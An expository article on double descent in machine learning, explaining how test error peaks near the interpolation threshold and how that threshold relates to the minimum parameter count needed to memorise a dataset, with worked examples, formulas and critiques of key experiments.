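# Double descent and the minimum number of parameters needed to memorise a dataset

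## Parameters, exact fitting and test error

Double descent is a pattern in machine learning in which a model's error on new data first falls as the model grows, then rises to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named the pattern in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2019). The model size at the peak is related to the minimum number of parameters needed to memorise a dataset, but it doesn't measure that minimum, and the two numbers can be far apart. Mathematicians have studied the minimum separately, by proving theorems about the smallest network that can reproduce any list of labels.

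### Models, losses and labels

Here, a model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a score for each of ten possible labels. Training means choosing the parameters so that the outputs match a set of labelled examples. In the theory, n is the number of training examples, p the number of parameters, d the number of values in each input and K the number of outputs or classes.

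Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a neuron in a neural network as a function σ(w·x + b). It multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and applies a fixed non-linear function σ to the sum. The d weights and b are its d + 1 parameters. A network with H neurons that receive the input and K output units that each receive all H results has (d + 1)H + (H + 1)K parameters.

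CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in 10 classes, with each image 32 by 32 pixels (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) cropped the images to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 2,352. Their smallest network had one layer of 512 neurons between input and output. By the formula, it had 2,353 × 512 + 513 × 10 = 1,209,866 parameters, about 24 for every training image.

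Training lowers a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. Squared loss is (f(x) − y)², summed over the outputs if there are several. Cross-entropy loss suits models that output a probability for each class. It equals minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The choice of loss matters when comparing experiments. Belkin and colleagues used squared loss, while *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019), which showed double descent in modern deep networks, used cross-entropy for its image classifiers.

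Training error is the average error on the n training examples. Test error is the average error on examples not used in training. For a classifier, "error" usually means the share of examples it misclassifies. Training error is a poor guide to test error because, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* explains, the trained model depends on the same examples used to calculate its training error.

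A model interpolates its training set when it fits every example exactly, so that training error is zero. Under squared loss, this requires every output to equal its target number. Classification is easier because the correct class only has to receive the highest score, so cross-entropy loss can still be well above zero when training error reaches zero. In practice, experimenters accept a training error close to zero.

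Researchers also often add label noise, deliberately corrupting some of the training labels to make the data harder to fit. Its definition varies slightly. Nakkiran and colleagues give each label a fixed probability of being replaced with a random wrong class, and do this once, before training starts. Zhang and colleagues instead draw each replacement at random from all ten classes, so about a tenth of the replacements are correct by chance. A setting of 20% therefore means about 20% wrong labels in the first scheme and 18% in the second.

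### The bias-variance trade-off

Suppose someone draws many training sets from the same source and fits the same kind of model to each. For squared loss, the expected error on a new example then splits into three terms:

expected test error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. The noise term comes from randomness in the labels, and no model can remove it. A straight line fitted to curved data has high bias because it can't match the curve, however much data it is given. A very flexible curve has low bias, but it also fits the random details of its training set, so its variance is high.

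According to classical statistics, bias falls and variance rises as a model gains parameters, and their sum makes test error a U-shaped function of model size. Teachers usually show this with polynomials of increasing order k. In the example in Gardos's *Generalization* (2026), test error is lowest at k = 3. On this view, an interpolating model is far up the right-hand side of the U. Belkin and colleagues quote a popular statistics textbook's warning that such a model is "overfit to the training data and will typically generalize poorly".

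The three-term formula is an identity, but the U-shaped curve also requires variance to keep rising as parameters are added, and that assumption is questionable. Zhang and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR-10 without regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, to restrain the fit. It classified every training image and 85.75% of the test images correctly. They then replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained the same network again. It fitted those labels perfectly too, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about what guessing achieves.

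A model with zero training error can therefore predict test data well or not at all. *Memorizing without overfitting* (2020) reaches the same view by analysing linear regression and a related model with hidden features, in which interpolation and overfitting occur independently once there are many parameters. These results do not imply that good predictions require interpolation. Belkin (2021) points out in *Fit without fear* that in some models a little regularisation provably predicts better than an exact fit.

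### Counting equations and unknowns

The number of parameters needed for an exact fit is simplest to work out for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of p fixed features of the input. The features can be nonlinear functions of the input. For example, the cubic w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + w₃x³ is a linear model because its output is linear in the four weights.

Two points determine a line. To pass through (1, 3) and (3, 7), the line w₀ + w₁x must satisfy w₀ + w₁ = 3 and w₀ + 3w₁ = 7, and the only solution is w₀ = 1, w₁ = 2. If we add a third point at (2, 6), the system has no solution, because the line through the first two points passes through (2, 5).

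A cubic has four weights and can meet four points. For the labels 1, 2, 1 and 4 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the equations are:

- w₀ = 1
- w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 2
- w₀ + 2w₁ + 4w₂ + 8w₃ = 1
- w₀ + 3w₁ + 9w₂ + 27w₃ = 4

The only solution is the curve 1 + 4x − 4x² + x³. It fits all four labels exactly, but at x = 4 it is already 17, though no label exceeds 4. The textbook warning refers to this sort of behaviour.

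In general, fitting n examples exactly with p weights means solving n equations in p unknowns. If p < n, there is normally no exact solution; if p = n, there is normally exactly one; and if p > n, there are infinitely many. The course slides *Interpolation and Double Descent* show the same thing with a flexible curve called a spline, which fits all 20 noisy points once it has 20 degrees of freedom.

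A model with n weights may be unable to fit n training examples exactly, because some of its features may be redundant. If two features are always equal, the second adds a weight but no flexibility. *Memorizing without overfitting* therefore places the start of interpolation where the number of independent features, measured on the training data, reaches n.

Models with several outputs need more parameters to fit the training data exactly. For ten classes, the usual target under squared loss is a list of ten numbers, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine, so each example gives ten equations. With n examples and K outputs there are nK equations, so a linear model with separate weights for each output needs p = nK parameters. Belkin and colleagues expect the same formula to hold for neural networks.

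For neural networks the argument is only a rule of thumb, because the n equations f(w, xᵢ) = yᵢ are no longer linear in the weights. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, describe n unknowns as generically enough for n equations, meaning enough except in special cases. One such case is w² = −1, a single equation in one unknown that has no real solution. Non-linear equations can also allow one parameter to satisfy many conditions at once.

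### When training succeeds and when a solution exists

The interpolation threshold is the point at which a given training procedure first reaches about zero training error. The minimum parameter count is the smallest number of parameters for which some setting of the weights fits the data, whether or not training would find it. Researchers can find the threshold by training larger and larger networks until one fits, but establishing the minimum takes a proof. For example, Zhang and colleagues construct a network that can fit any labels on n distinct points by writing down suitable weights directly.

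For the same kind of network and the same labelled data, the minimum number of parameters needed to memorise the data cannot exceed the interpolation threshold, because a training run that fits the data exactly shows that suitable weights exist. The minimum may be lower than the threshold.

One source of the gap is the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. The usual choice, stochastic gradient descent, takes many small steps, each lowering the loss on a few examples. Belkin and colleagues note that in small networks its result depends heavily on the starting weights, and that it can stop at a poor solution when a better one exists. The training data and the length of training also matter, though neither changes the number of parameters in the network. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the threshold moves to larger networks when they add label noise or train on randomly altered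 copies of the images, while longer training lets a given network fit more examples.

The minimum number of parameters also depends on the precision allowed for the weights. Consider a model that outputs the sign of sin(bx), whose only parameter is b, with inputs at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. For any list of plus and minus labels, some value of b reproduces it, so the minimum parameter count is one however long the list. But b needs roughly one more decimal digit for each additional point, and an ordinary 32-bit number holds about seven digits. A theorem that allows weights of unlimited size or precision can therefore establish that a network exists even if no computer could train or store it. Bubeck and Sellke limit the size of the weights in their theorem on smooth fits, and prove that this limit is necessary once a network has three layers.

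Structure in the data can also lower the requirement. Theorems about memorisation usually concern networks that can fit every possible labelling, whereas an experiment uses a single labelling that may follow a simple rule. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) analyses a linear model with two classes, where a share of the labels is random and the rest follow a rule. Under squared loss, the threshold for fitting every example stays at one example per weight, whatever the random share, as the equation count predicts. Hinge loss penalises an output only if it lies on the wrong side of the class boundary or too close to it, so the model has to satisfy inequalities rather than equations. With entirely random labels, this raises the threshold to two examples per weight. The threshold grows without limit as the random share shrinks,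 and for small shares an eightfold cut roughly doubles it. So even for the simplest model, the rule of one parameter per example depends on the loss function as well as the model.

### 50,000 examples in 10 classes

For CIFAR-10, counting one equation per image gives a minimum of 50,000 parameters, while counting one for each of an image's ten outputs gives 500,000. Zhang and colleagues fitted random labels using networks with between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters. These networks exceed both figures, so the result is consistent with either rule and does not show which is correct.

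A third way to count starts from the information in the labels. A label drawn at random from ten equally likely classes carries log₂(10), or about 3.32 bits. For the whole training set that comes to

50,000 × log₂(10) ≈ 166,000 bits,

or about 21 kilobytes. CIFAR-10 has exactly 5,000 training images in each class, and knowing this in advance would save only about 66 bits.

There are 10^50,000 ways to label the images, and a network of any design that can produce all of them needs at least one setting of its weights for each. Its weights must therefore hold at least 166,000 bits in total. The minimum number of parameters depends on how many useful bits each one can hold. Fitting the true labels takes fewer bits, because the images largely determine them. A network that can recognise ships doesn't need to store the labels of 5,000 ships one by one.

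## The double-descent curve found by Belkin and colleagues

Belkin and colleagues trained models of many sizes on training sets smaller than CIFAR-10's. They found that test error peaked close to the size at which a model has as many parameters as there are equations to solve for an exact fit. Their three main kinds of model were random features, neural networks with one hidden layer, and random forests. The evidence is strongest for random features. Critics have found problems with the other two experiments, and the problem with the random forest experiment is serious.

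### Random features on handwritten digits

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits in ten classes. Its images have 784 pixels, so d = 784. Belkin and colleagues took n = 10,000 of them and fitted a model called random Fourier features:

h(x) = Σₖ aₖ φ(x; vₖ), with φ(x; v) = e^(i⟨v, x⟩) and k running from 1 to N.

Each of the N features is a wave over the space of possible images, with its direction and frequency set by a vector v of random numbers. Training adjusts only the weights aₖ and leaves the random vectors unchanged, so this is a linear model in the sense used above. It is also a two-layer network whose first layer is fixed. The weights are complex numbers, each counted as one parameter. For ten classes, the model has ten outputs, each with its own N weights.

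Training minimised squared loss. When N was larger than n, the experimenters chose the minimum-norm solution, which is the exact fit whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. (The norm is the square root of that sum.)

As N grew, test error followed the classical U, then rose to a sharp peak at N = 10,000, where the model had just enough features for an exact fit. At the peak, the model could not classify new digits. With more features, the error fell again, eventually below the lowest point of the U. The norm of the weights was also largest at N = 10,000 and shrank as N increased further. As N goes to infinity, the model approaches a kernel machine, which calculates the limiting minimum-norm function directly, without listing features. The kernel machine predicted better than the model at any finite N.

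The same thing happened with 10,000 examples each from CIFAR-10, a set of house-number photographs, a set of speech recordings and a set of newsgroup posts. The threshold was at 10,000 features each time, although the number of classes ranged from 10 to 48, because each class has its own set of weights, one per feature. With n examples and K classes, the threshold is therefore nK weights, or 100,000 for MNIST. If a model of this kind were trained on all of CIFAR-10, its test error should peak at 50,000 features, or 500,000 weights.

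Belkin and colleagues also tested models on an artificial problem, learning a periodic function on a circle from n = 256 points. Over 20 repetitions, the average error peaked at 256 features, whether or not they added noise to the labels. So the peak isn't specific to image data, and it can occur without mislabelled examples.

### Why a larger model can give a smoother fit

Every model to the right of the peak has zero training error, so training error can't explain why the larger ones predict better. Belkin and colleagues attribute the improvement to smoothness. A larger class of functions contains more functions that pass through all the training points, and some of these are smoother than any that do so in the smaller class. The minimum-norm rule selects a smooth one because functions with a small norm tend to vary gently.

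At N = n there is normally only one exact fit, so the rule makes no difference and the model uses that fit, however wild it is. Adding a feature usually lowers the smallest available norm and can't raise it, because the old solution is still available with a weight of zero on the new feature. In a one-dimensional example, Belkin and colleagues fitted 10 points using features of the form max(v₁x + v₂, 0). The norm, scaled by √N, was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000, and the curve fitted with 4,000 features looked much smoother.

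They support the argument with a theorem. Suppose the labels come, without noise, from a function h* in the kernel machine's class, and the n inputs fall uniformly at random in a d-dimensional cube. Then with high probability every function h in that class that fits the data exactly satisfies

|h(x) − h*(x)| < A e^(−B(n/log n)^(1/d)) (‖h*‖ + ‖h‖)

at every point x of the cube, where A and B are constants and ‖h‖ is the norm of h. The smaller the norm of the fit, the tighter the guarantee, and the minimum-norm fit has the tightest.

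This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that a fit with a larger norm predicts worse. It is also nearly useless for images, because with d = 784 and n = 10,000, (n/log n)^(1/d) is about 1.01 and grows so slowly with n that more data barely improve the guarantee. The better evidence for the explanation is that the measured norms rise and fall with the test error. Even so, a smooth fit helps only if the true relationship between inputs and labels is fairly smooth, which Belkin and colleagues assume is true of the datasets they studied.

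### Two-layer networks

In an ordinary network, training adjusts the first layer too. Belkin and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of H neurons on n = 4,000 MNIST images. With d = 784 and K = 10, the parameter formula gives

p = (784 + 1)H + (H + 1) × 10 = 795H + 10.

Belkin and colleagues observed the interpolation threshold at nK = 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden neurons according to the formula. Test error peaked near this threshold and fell again in wider networks, much as it had with random features.

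These results are harder to interpret because two things changed at the threshold of 40,000 parameters. The networks became large enough to fit the data, and the experimenters changed how they set the starting weights. Below the threshold, each network began with the trained weights of the next smaller one, plus small random weights for its extra neurons. The experimenters called this weight reuse, and used it to make small networks less sensitive to their starting weights. Above the threshold, every network began with entirely random weights.

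Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, argue that the switch in starting method may have caused the second descent on MNIST. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, again reusing weights below nK, here 10,000 parameters. The second descent began exactly where the starting method changed.

They also compared the networks using a new measure, feature-similarity complexity. It treats a model as simple if it represents different inputs in similar ways, and is defined as

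complexity = 1 − the average of cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between the feature vectors of two inputs drawn at random. If all the feature vectors point the same way, the complexity is 0 and the model can't treat any input differently from the rest. If they are all at right angles, it is 1. In a neural network the features change during training, so Allerbo and Schön use the gradient of the output with respect to the weights as the feature vector. They average the complexity over the whole of training, giving most weight to the steps that reduced the loss most. On this measure the large MNIST networks with random starts were less complex than the smaller ones with reused weights. When they plotted test error against complexity instead of size, the double descent disappeared.

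But weight reuse can't be the whole explanation. Belkin and colleagues also ran the MNIST experiment with random starting weights at every size. The results varied much more from run to run, and training loss no longer fell steadily as the networks grew, but they report that the double descent was "still clearly discernible". Small and large networks may still have been trained differently in this version. In the main experiment, Belkin and colleagues trained networks below the threshold with a shrinking step size and stopped once the network classified every training image correctly, but they trained networks above it with a fixed step size for 6,000 passes through the data. They don't mention changing these rules for the version without weight reuse.

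Allerbo and Schön themselves provide cleaner evidence. They trained networks of different sizes to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, using the same kind of random start, the same learning rate and 10,000 passes for each. Test error still showed double descent as they added hidden neurons. The double descent disappeared only when they plotted test error against their complexity measure, because beyond a certain size the wider networks were less complex by that measure. This result is about what complexity means and doesn't affect how many parameters the network has at the peak.

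### The nK rule

Because the threshold in these networks matched the number of equations, nK, Belkin and colleagues treat nK as a general rule for how many parameters interpolation needs. For CIFAR-10, nK is 500,000. A network with one hidden layer and the 2,352 inputs that Zhang and colleagues used has that many parameters when it has about 212 hidden neurons. The smallest network Zhang and colleagues used had 512, about 2.4 times as many as the rule requires.

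Belkin and colleagues also apply the rule to ImageNet, which has about 10⁶ photographs in about 10³ classes, and estimate that fitting it exactly may take 10⁹ parameters. Many networks built for ImageNet were much smaller. For example, *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) gives VGG's size as 155 million parameters, less than a sixth of the estimate. Belkin and colleagues conclude that such networks are to the left of the peak, where the classical U-shaped curve is the better guide.

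This is a long extrapolation. The MNIST networks had one hidden layer and were trained on 4,000 small images with squared loss, whereas ImageNet has about 250 times as many examples and 100 times as many classes, and its networks have many layers. There was also evidence that the number of parameters needed per example isn't fixed. Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018) found in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* that, in networks with several hidden layers, the threshold grew in proportion to n when the labels were random, but more slowly on real digits.

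### Random forests and the horizontal axis

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular pixel is darker than a set value. Each input ends up in one of the tree's leaves, and the prediction is the average label of the training examples in that leaf. A tree with n leaves can fit n examples, and fewer leaves are enough when examples with the same label share a leaf. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, which differ because each tree considers a random selection of the input values when choosing each question.

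Belkin and colleagues fitted a single tree to 10,000 MNIST images and gradually raised the limit on its leaves to 2,000. They then kept that limit and increased the number of trees from one to 20. When they plotted both stages on one continuous axis, test error showed a double descent. They found a similar curve for boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. For boosting, they first added trees until the model fitted the data, and then averaged several such models.

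Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, object that the horizontal axis switches from one quantity to another halfway along. They reproduced the forest experiment and varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, test error either traced a single U as the leaves increased, or fell and levelled off. With the number of leaves fixed, it fell and levelled off as the trees increased. The second descent appeared only when they joined a curve of the first kind to one of the second, and they could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees at a different point. The boosting curve also turned out to be two separate curves joined together.

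The objection holds for forests and boosting. Averaging many trees improves predictions, but where the peak appears depends on when the experimenter stops adding leaves. These two experiments therefore can't show how many parameters a model needs before its test error starts falling again.

Curth and colleagues extend the objection to random features, where it is less obvious that anything changes. They prove that when N is larger than n, the minimum-norm solution equals an ordinary least-squares fit to just n new features, each combining the N original ones. Past the threshold, the model still fits only n dimensions, and the surplus features improve the combinations. Again they varied the two quantities separately. Test error followed a U-shaped curve as they increased the number of combinations and fell steadily as they added surplus features. By switching between the two at different points,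 they could move the peak away from N = n or produce several peaks. Some of the models with a second descent never fitted their training data exactly.

The objection is weaker in this case. The original experiment changed only the number of features and used one rule throughout, since a unique least-squares solution is also the one with the smallest norm. The change at N = n comes from the algebra, not from a choice the experimenters made. Curth and colleagues do give a good explanation of why the error falls after the threshold, and they warn that the peak results from this way of fitting and does not occur in every model with N = n.

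Curth and colleagues also propose replacing the number of parameters with an effective number. All the models they study predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, s₁(x)y₁ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ. The effective number of parameters is n times the sum of the squared weights sᵢ(x)², averaged over the test inputs. If a model averages the labels of the k nearest training examples, each weight is 1/k and the effective number is n/k. Adding trees to a forest or surplus features to a linear model lowers the effective number, and when they plot test error against it, the double-descent curves become U-shaped.

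Allerbo and Schön reply that this measure is too close to test error. They show that if the labels are pure noise with variance σ², the expected test error is σ²(1 + m/n), where m is the effective number of parameters. In that case error has to rise with m, so a plot of error against m could never show a second descent. Real labels aren't pure noise, so the measure tracks test error less closely on MNIST, but the criticism seems fair.

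Their own measure, feature-similarity complexity, gives the opposite result for these two models. It rises with the number of random features and along the whole forest axis, as first leaves and then trees are added. Test error plotted against this measure still has a second descent in both cases. So the two groups disagree about whether a forest of 20 trees is more complex than a single tree. Both repeated the random-feature experiment and agree that it shows a second descent as the number of features increases.

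### Earlier findings, and why few people noticed

In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020), a letter to the journal that had published the 2019 paper, Loog, Viering and colleagues pointed out that the peak was already in the literature. In 1989 Vallet and two co-authors found it in experiments with artificial data, using linear classifiers and the minimum-norm solution. They varied the number of examples rather than the number of features, but the peak depends on the ratio of the two. In 1990 Opper and colleagues gave the first theoretical result, proving that, in particular settings and for very large N, the minimum-norm solution improves as soon as n/N moves away from 1. In 2000 Duin published curves on real data that look much like the MNIST curve for random features.

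Some of this early work also showed that the peak doesn't always appear. In Duin's experiments, the linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin, had no peak. Loog and colleagues suggest that some loss functions may not produce double descent.

Advani and Saxe later studied neural networks, using a "student" network that learns from the noisy outputs of a "teacher" network. For linear networks, they calculated the exact test error at every moment of training. The error spiked where the number of parameters equalled the number of examples, and the spike grew with longer training. In simulations with non-linear networks, overtraining was again worst when the student's size matched that of the training set, and making the student either smaller or larger reduced it.

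Spigler and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers to tell even digits from odd ones, using up to 50,000 MNIST images. As the networks grew, test error fell, rose to a sharp peak at the size where training first reached zero loss, and then declined slowly. They compared this point to jamming in physics, which occurs at the density where packed grains can no longer avoid touching. The peaks for three training set sizes lined up when they divided network size by the threshold for each set.

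Belkin and colleagues cite both papers as earlier observations of the change at the threshold. Their own contribution was to name the pattern, connect it with the textbook U-shaped curve, and look for it in many kinds of model. Loog and colleagues agree that the results go well beyond the older work on linear models. They reject only the suggestion that earlier researchers had overlooked the curve.

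Belkin and colleagues offered several reasons why the double-descent curve might have escaped notice. Classical statistics mostly used a small, fixed set of features, so nobody increased N past n. Statisticians who did use richer models nearly always added regularisation, which lowers the peak or hides it. Random Fourier features were invented as a substitute for kernel machines that needs less computation, but they save computation only when N is far below n. In neural networks the peak covers a narrow range of sizes, so an experimenter who tries only a few widths can easily miss it.

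Practitioners also usually stop training a network once its error on held-out data stops improving, which can hide the peak. When Spigler and colleagues plotted each network's lowest test error during training, instead of its error at the end, the peak vanished.

Curth and colleagues add a reason based on how statisticians used to measure error. Much of the classical theory concerned error on the training inputs with freshly drawn labels. At those inputs, an interpolating model of any size returns the training labels, so every model past the threshold has the same error and a second descent can't appear.

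## Why test error peaks when the model can barely fit the data

For linear regression with squared loss, mathematicians can calculate the whole double-descent curve and see what causes the peak. The very large weights that Belkin and colleagues measured at the peak magnify any noise in the labels. Researchers have proved this for linear regression and several kinds of random features, but it is still partly conjecture for deep networks.

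### How an exact fit magnifies noise

Suppose the true label always equals the first of two features. Two training examples have the features (1, 1) and (1, 1.01). Both labels should be 1, but noise raises the second to 1.1. An exact fit then requires:

- w₁ + w₂ = 1
- w₁ + 1.01w₂ = 1.1

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.01w₂ = 0.1, so w₂ = 10 and w₁ = −9. For a new example with features (1, 2), the model predicts 11, but the true value is 1. Noise of 0.1 has caused an error of 10 because the two training examples are almost identical, and fitting a difference of 0.1 in their labels with a difference of only 0.01 in one feature requires a large weight.

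If we add a third feature that has nothing to do with the label and equals 0 in the first example and 1 in the second, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly. The minimum-norm solution has weights of about 0.50, 0.50 and 0.095. The third weight accounts for nearly all the noise, so the others no longer have to be large. If the third feature is 0 in the new example, the prediction is 1.5, and the error falls from 10 to 0.5. The remaining error arises because the two training examples barely distinguish the first feature from the second, so the minimum-norm rule splits the weight equally between them.

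The general case works the same way. Let X be the matrix with one row for each of the n examples and one column for each of the p features. Its singular values s₁, s₂, … measure how strongly the training inputs vary along a set of perpendicular directions. To find the weights, least squares divides the part of the labels associated with each direction by that direction's singular value. If the label noise has variance σ², it adds on average

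σ² (1/s₁² + 1/s₂² + …)

to the squared error of the weights, where the sum runs over the non-zero singular values. The two-feature example has singular values of about 2 and 0.005, so the fit multiplies noise in the weaker direction by about 200.

For a large matrix of n examples and p random features with variance 1, the non-zero singular values lie roughly between |√n − √p| and √n + √p. With 100 examples, the range is 5 to 15 for 25 features, 0 to 20 for 100 features, and 10 to 30 for 400 features. The smallest of these values comes close to zero only when p is close to n. When there are far fewer features than examples, the data cover every direction well. Near-duplicates like the pair above become rare when there are far more features than examples, because any two examples are likely to differ clearly in many features.

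Having more features than examples also introduces a bias, which Zhao (2026) derives alongside the noise term in *From Approximation to Emergence*. The n examples span only n of the p directions, and the minimum-norm solution sets the weights to zero in the others. If the features are independent and have equal variance, those n directions contain on average a share n/p of the squared length of the true weights, and the model misses the remaining 1 − n/p. This bias grows with p, while the noise term shrinks.

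### The exact test error

*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) calculates the expected test error for any finite n and p. Its main model has D independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is a weighted sum of all D features plus noise of variance σ². The learner fits only p of the features by least squares, choosing the minimum-norm solution if there are several.

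Let B be the sum of the squared true weights on the features the learner uses, and C the same sum for the features left out. The expected squared error on a new example is:

- for p ≤ n − 2: (C + σ²) × (1 + p/(n − p − 1))
- for p = n − 1, n or n + 1: infinite
- for p ≥ n + 2: B(1 − n/p) + (C + σ²) × (1 + n/(p − n − 1))

C appears next to σ² because the omitted features are independent of the ones in use, so the learner can't distinguish their effect on the label from noise. The second factor in each formula multiplies the noise and comes from the sum of inverse squared singular values. The term B(1 − n/p) is the signal lost in directions the examples don't span.

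The infinite values are averages over all possible training sets. A single training set almost certainly gives a finite error, but nearly singular training sets occur often enough, and produce large enough errors, to make the average infinite.

As an example, take n = 100 training examples and D = 1,000 available features. Suppose the squared true weights add up to 1 and the noise variance is 0.04. If the learner picks its p features at random, B averages p/1,000 and C averages 1 − p/1,000.

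| Features used (p) | Omitted signal plus noise | Noise multiplier | Lost signal | Expected test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.020 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.28 |
| 98 | 0.942 | 99 | 0 | 93.3 |
| 102 | 0.938 | 101 | 0.002 | 94.7 |
| 200 | 0.840 | 2.01 | 0.100 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.040 | 1.11 | 0.900 | 0.94 |

The error in the last column is the omitted signal plus noise, times the multiplier, plus the lost signal.

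A model with no features, which always predicts zero, has an error of 1.04. With 20 random features the error is already higher, so this curve has no first descent. To the right of the peak, the formula for this example simplifies to 0.84 + 93.9/(p − 101), which stays above 1.04 until p reaches 571. The error is lowest with all 1,000 features, but it is still only 9% below the error from predicting zero. Belkin, Hsu and Xu prove that using every feature is best whenever the ratio of signal to noise exceeds D/(D − n − 1). In this example the threshold is about 1.11 and the ratio is 25.

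Label noise causes little of the peak in this example. At p = 102, it contributes 0.04 × 101, or about 4, of the total error of 94.7. Almost all the rest comes from the 898 omitted features, so clean labels would still leave an error of about 90.7. The same mechanism can explain why Belkin and colleagues saw a peak on the circle problem without adding label noise. *Memorizing without overfitting* also finds that a model too simple for its data can overfit noiseless labels, because the signal it can't represent acts as noise.

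### When the larger model is better

The peak occurs at the same place whichever features the learner picks, but the benefit of adding features beyond it depends on that choice. Suppose the squared true weights fall in proportion to 1/j², where j is a feature's rank, and the learner adds features in order of importance, which Belkin, Hsu and Xu call "prescient" selection. With n, D and the noise as before, their formula gives a minimum error of about 0.085 at p = 26. The error still becomes infinite around p = 100, and in the second descent it falls only to about 0.43, near p = 130, before rising towards 0.94. A small model is therefore better when the learner knows which features matter. Random selection suits cases where many features each carry a little information and nobody knows which are best.

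The peak also occurs when features are not normally distributed. Belkin, Hsu and Xu analysed Fourier features on a circle, with noiseless labels. Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, extended the result to noisy labels and to models with fewer features than examples. For large n, p and D, the error is again infinite at p = n. With one-tenth as many examples as available features and no label noise, their formula gives an error of 1.7 when p = 2n and 0.9 when the model uses every feature, compared with 1.71 and 0.90 from the formula for normal features. Xu and colleagues also find that when labels are noisy enough, the best small model is better than the best large one.

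Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, let n and p grow together, with p/n approaching a fixed ratio γ. They require independent features with equal variance, but not normal ones. If the model includes every relevant feature and the squared true weights add up to r², the test error, not counting the noise in the new label, approaches:

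- for γ < 1: σ²γ/(1 − γ)
- for γ > 1: r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1)

With r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, the second expression falls to 0.36 at γ = 1.25 and then rises towards 1, the error from predicting zero. The second descent is short because increasing γ loses more of the signal without adding any relevant features.

Hastie and colleagues give another version of the formula for models that omit some relevant features. It matches the worked example above to within 1% at p = 20, 200 and 1,000. At p = 98 it gives about 47 instead of 93, because it is meant for very large n and ignores differences of one or two features, which matter next to the peak. They also prove that, when the model has all the relevant features, the norm of the weights becomes infinite at γ = 1 and falls as γ increases beyond 1.

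Test error can also keep falling indefinitely past the peak. Hastie and colleagues show this happens when the features are all noisy measurements of the same few hidden quantities. Each new feature adds information about those quantities, and the measurement errors average out. They consider this pattern the closest to what experimenters see in neural networks. It also fits the results for images, where many random features depend on the same underlying shapes.

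All these results use squared loss. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) finds double descent in linear classifiers too, but where the peak falls depends on the data. Combined with a companion analysis, the paper shows that it also depends on whether the loss is squared or logistic.

### Separate peaks at n = d and n = p

In ordinary linear regression each input value has one weight, so the number of parameters p equals the number of input values d. In a neural network, p is usually much larger than d. *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli, 2020) showed that a single model's test error can peak twice, once when the number of training examples equals d and again when it equals p.

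In one experiment, the model used random features of the form φ(v·x/√d), where v is a random vector, φ is a fixed non-linear function and d is the input dimension. Only the p output weights were trained. As the number of training examples n increased with p fixed, test error peaked at n = d and again at n = p when the label noise had a larger variance than the signal. With less noise, only the peak at n = p was visible.

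The explanation again involves small singular values. For large n, p and d, the matrix of features behaves like the sum of two parts:

- a linear part, made of weighted sums of the d inputs
- a non-linear part, which behaves like independent random numbers

The linear part can have at most d independent columns, however many features the model has. On its own, it would be nearly singular at n = d and produce an infinite test error. The non-linear part prevents this by keeping the singular values of the whole matrix away from zero, much as a penalty on large weights would. The error at n = d therefore has a finite peak, which is visible only when label noise is strong. At n = p the whole matrix is nearly singular, and the error diverges unless there is a penalty on large weights.

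The peak at n = d is larger when φ is nearly linear, and the peak at n = p is larger when φ is strongly non-linear. The peak at n = d comes entirely from fitting label noise, while the peak at n = p comes partly from the random choice of features, so it remains even when the labels have no noise.

d'Ascoli and colleagues saw the same two peaks in neural networks with three layers of weights and d = 196 inputs, which learned to imitate the noisy outputs of another network. On structured data such as CIFAR-10, they found several bumps below n = d, because neighbouring pixels are correlated and the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The main peak lay slightly above n = p, as the network could fit slightly more examples than it had parameters. Further bumps are possible. They cite work that produces any number of them by choosing the correlations between the inputs.

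When a model has more parameters than input dimensions (p > d), it also has more parameters than training examples at n = d, so it can already fit its training set exactly. A bump in test error at that point is therefore not an interpolation threshold, and it doesn't show how many parameters the model needs to memorise the data. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so a bump at or below about 3,000 training images could easily be caused by the input dimension instead.

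### From linear models to deep networks

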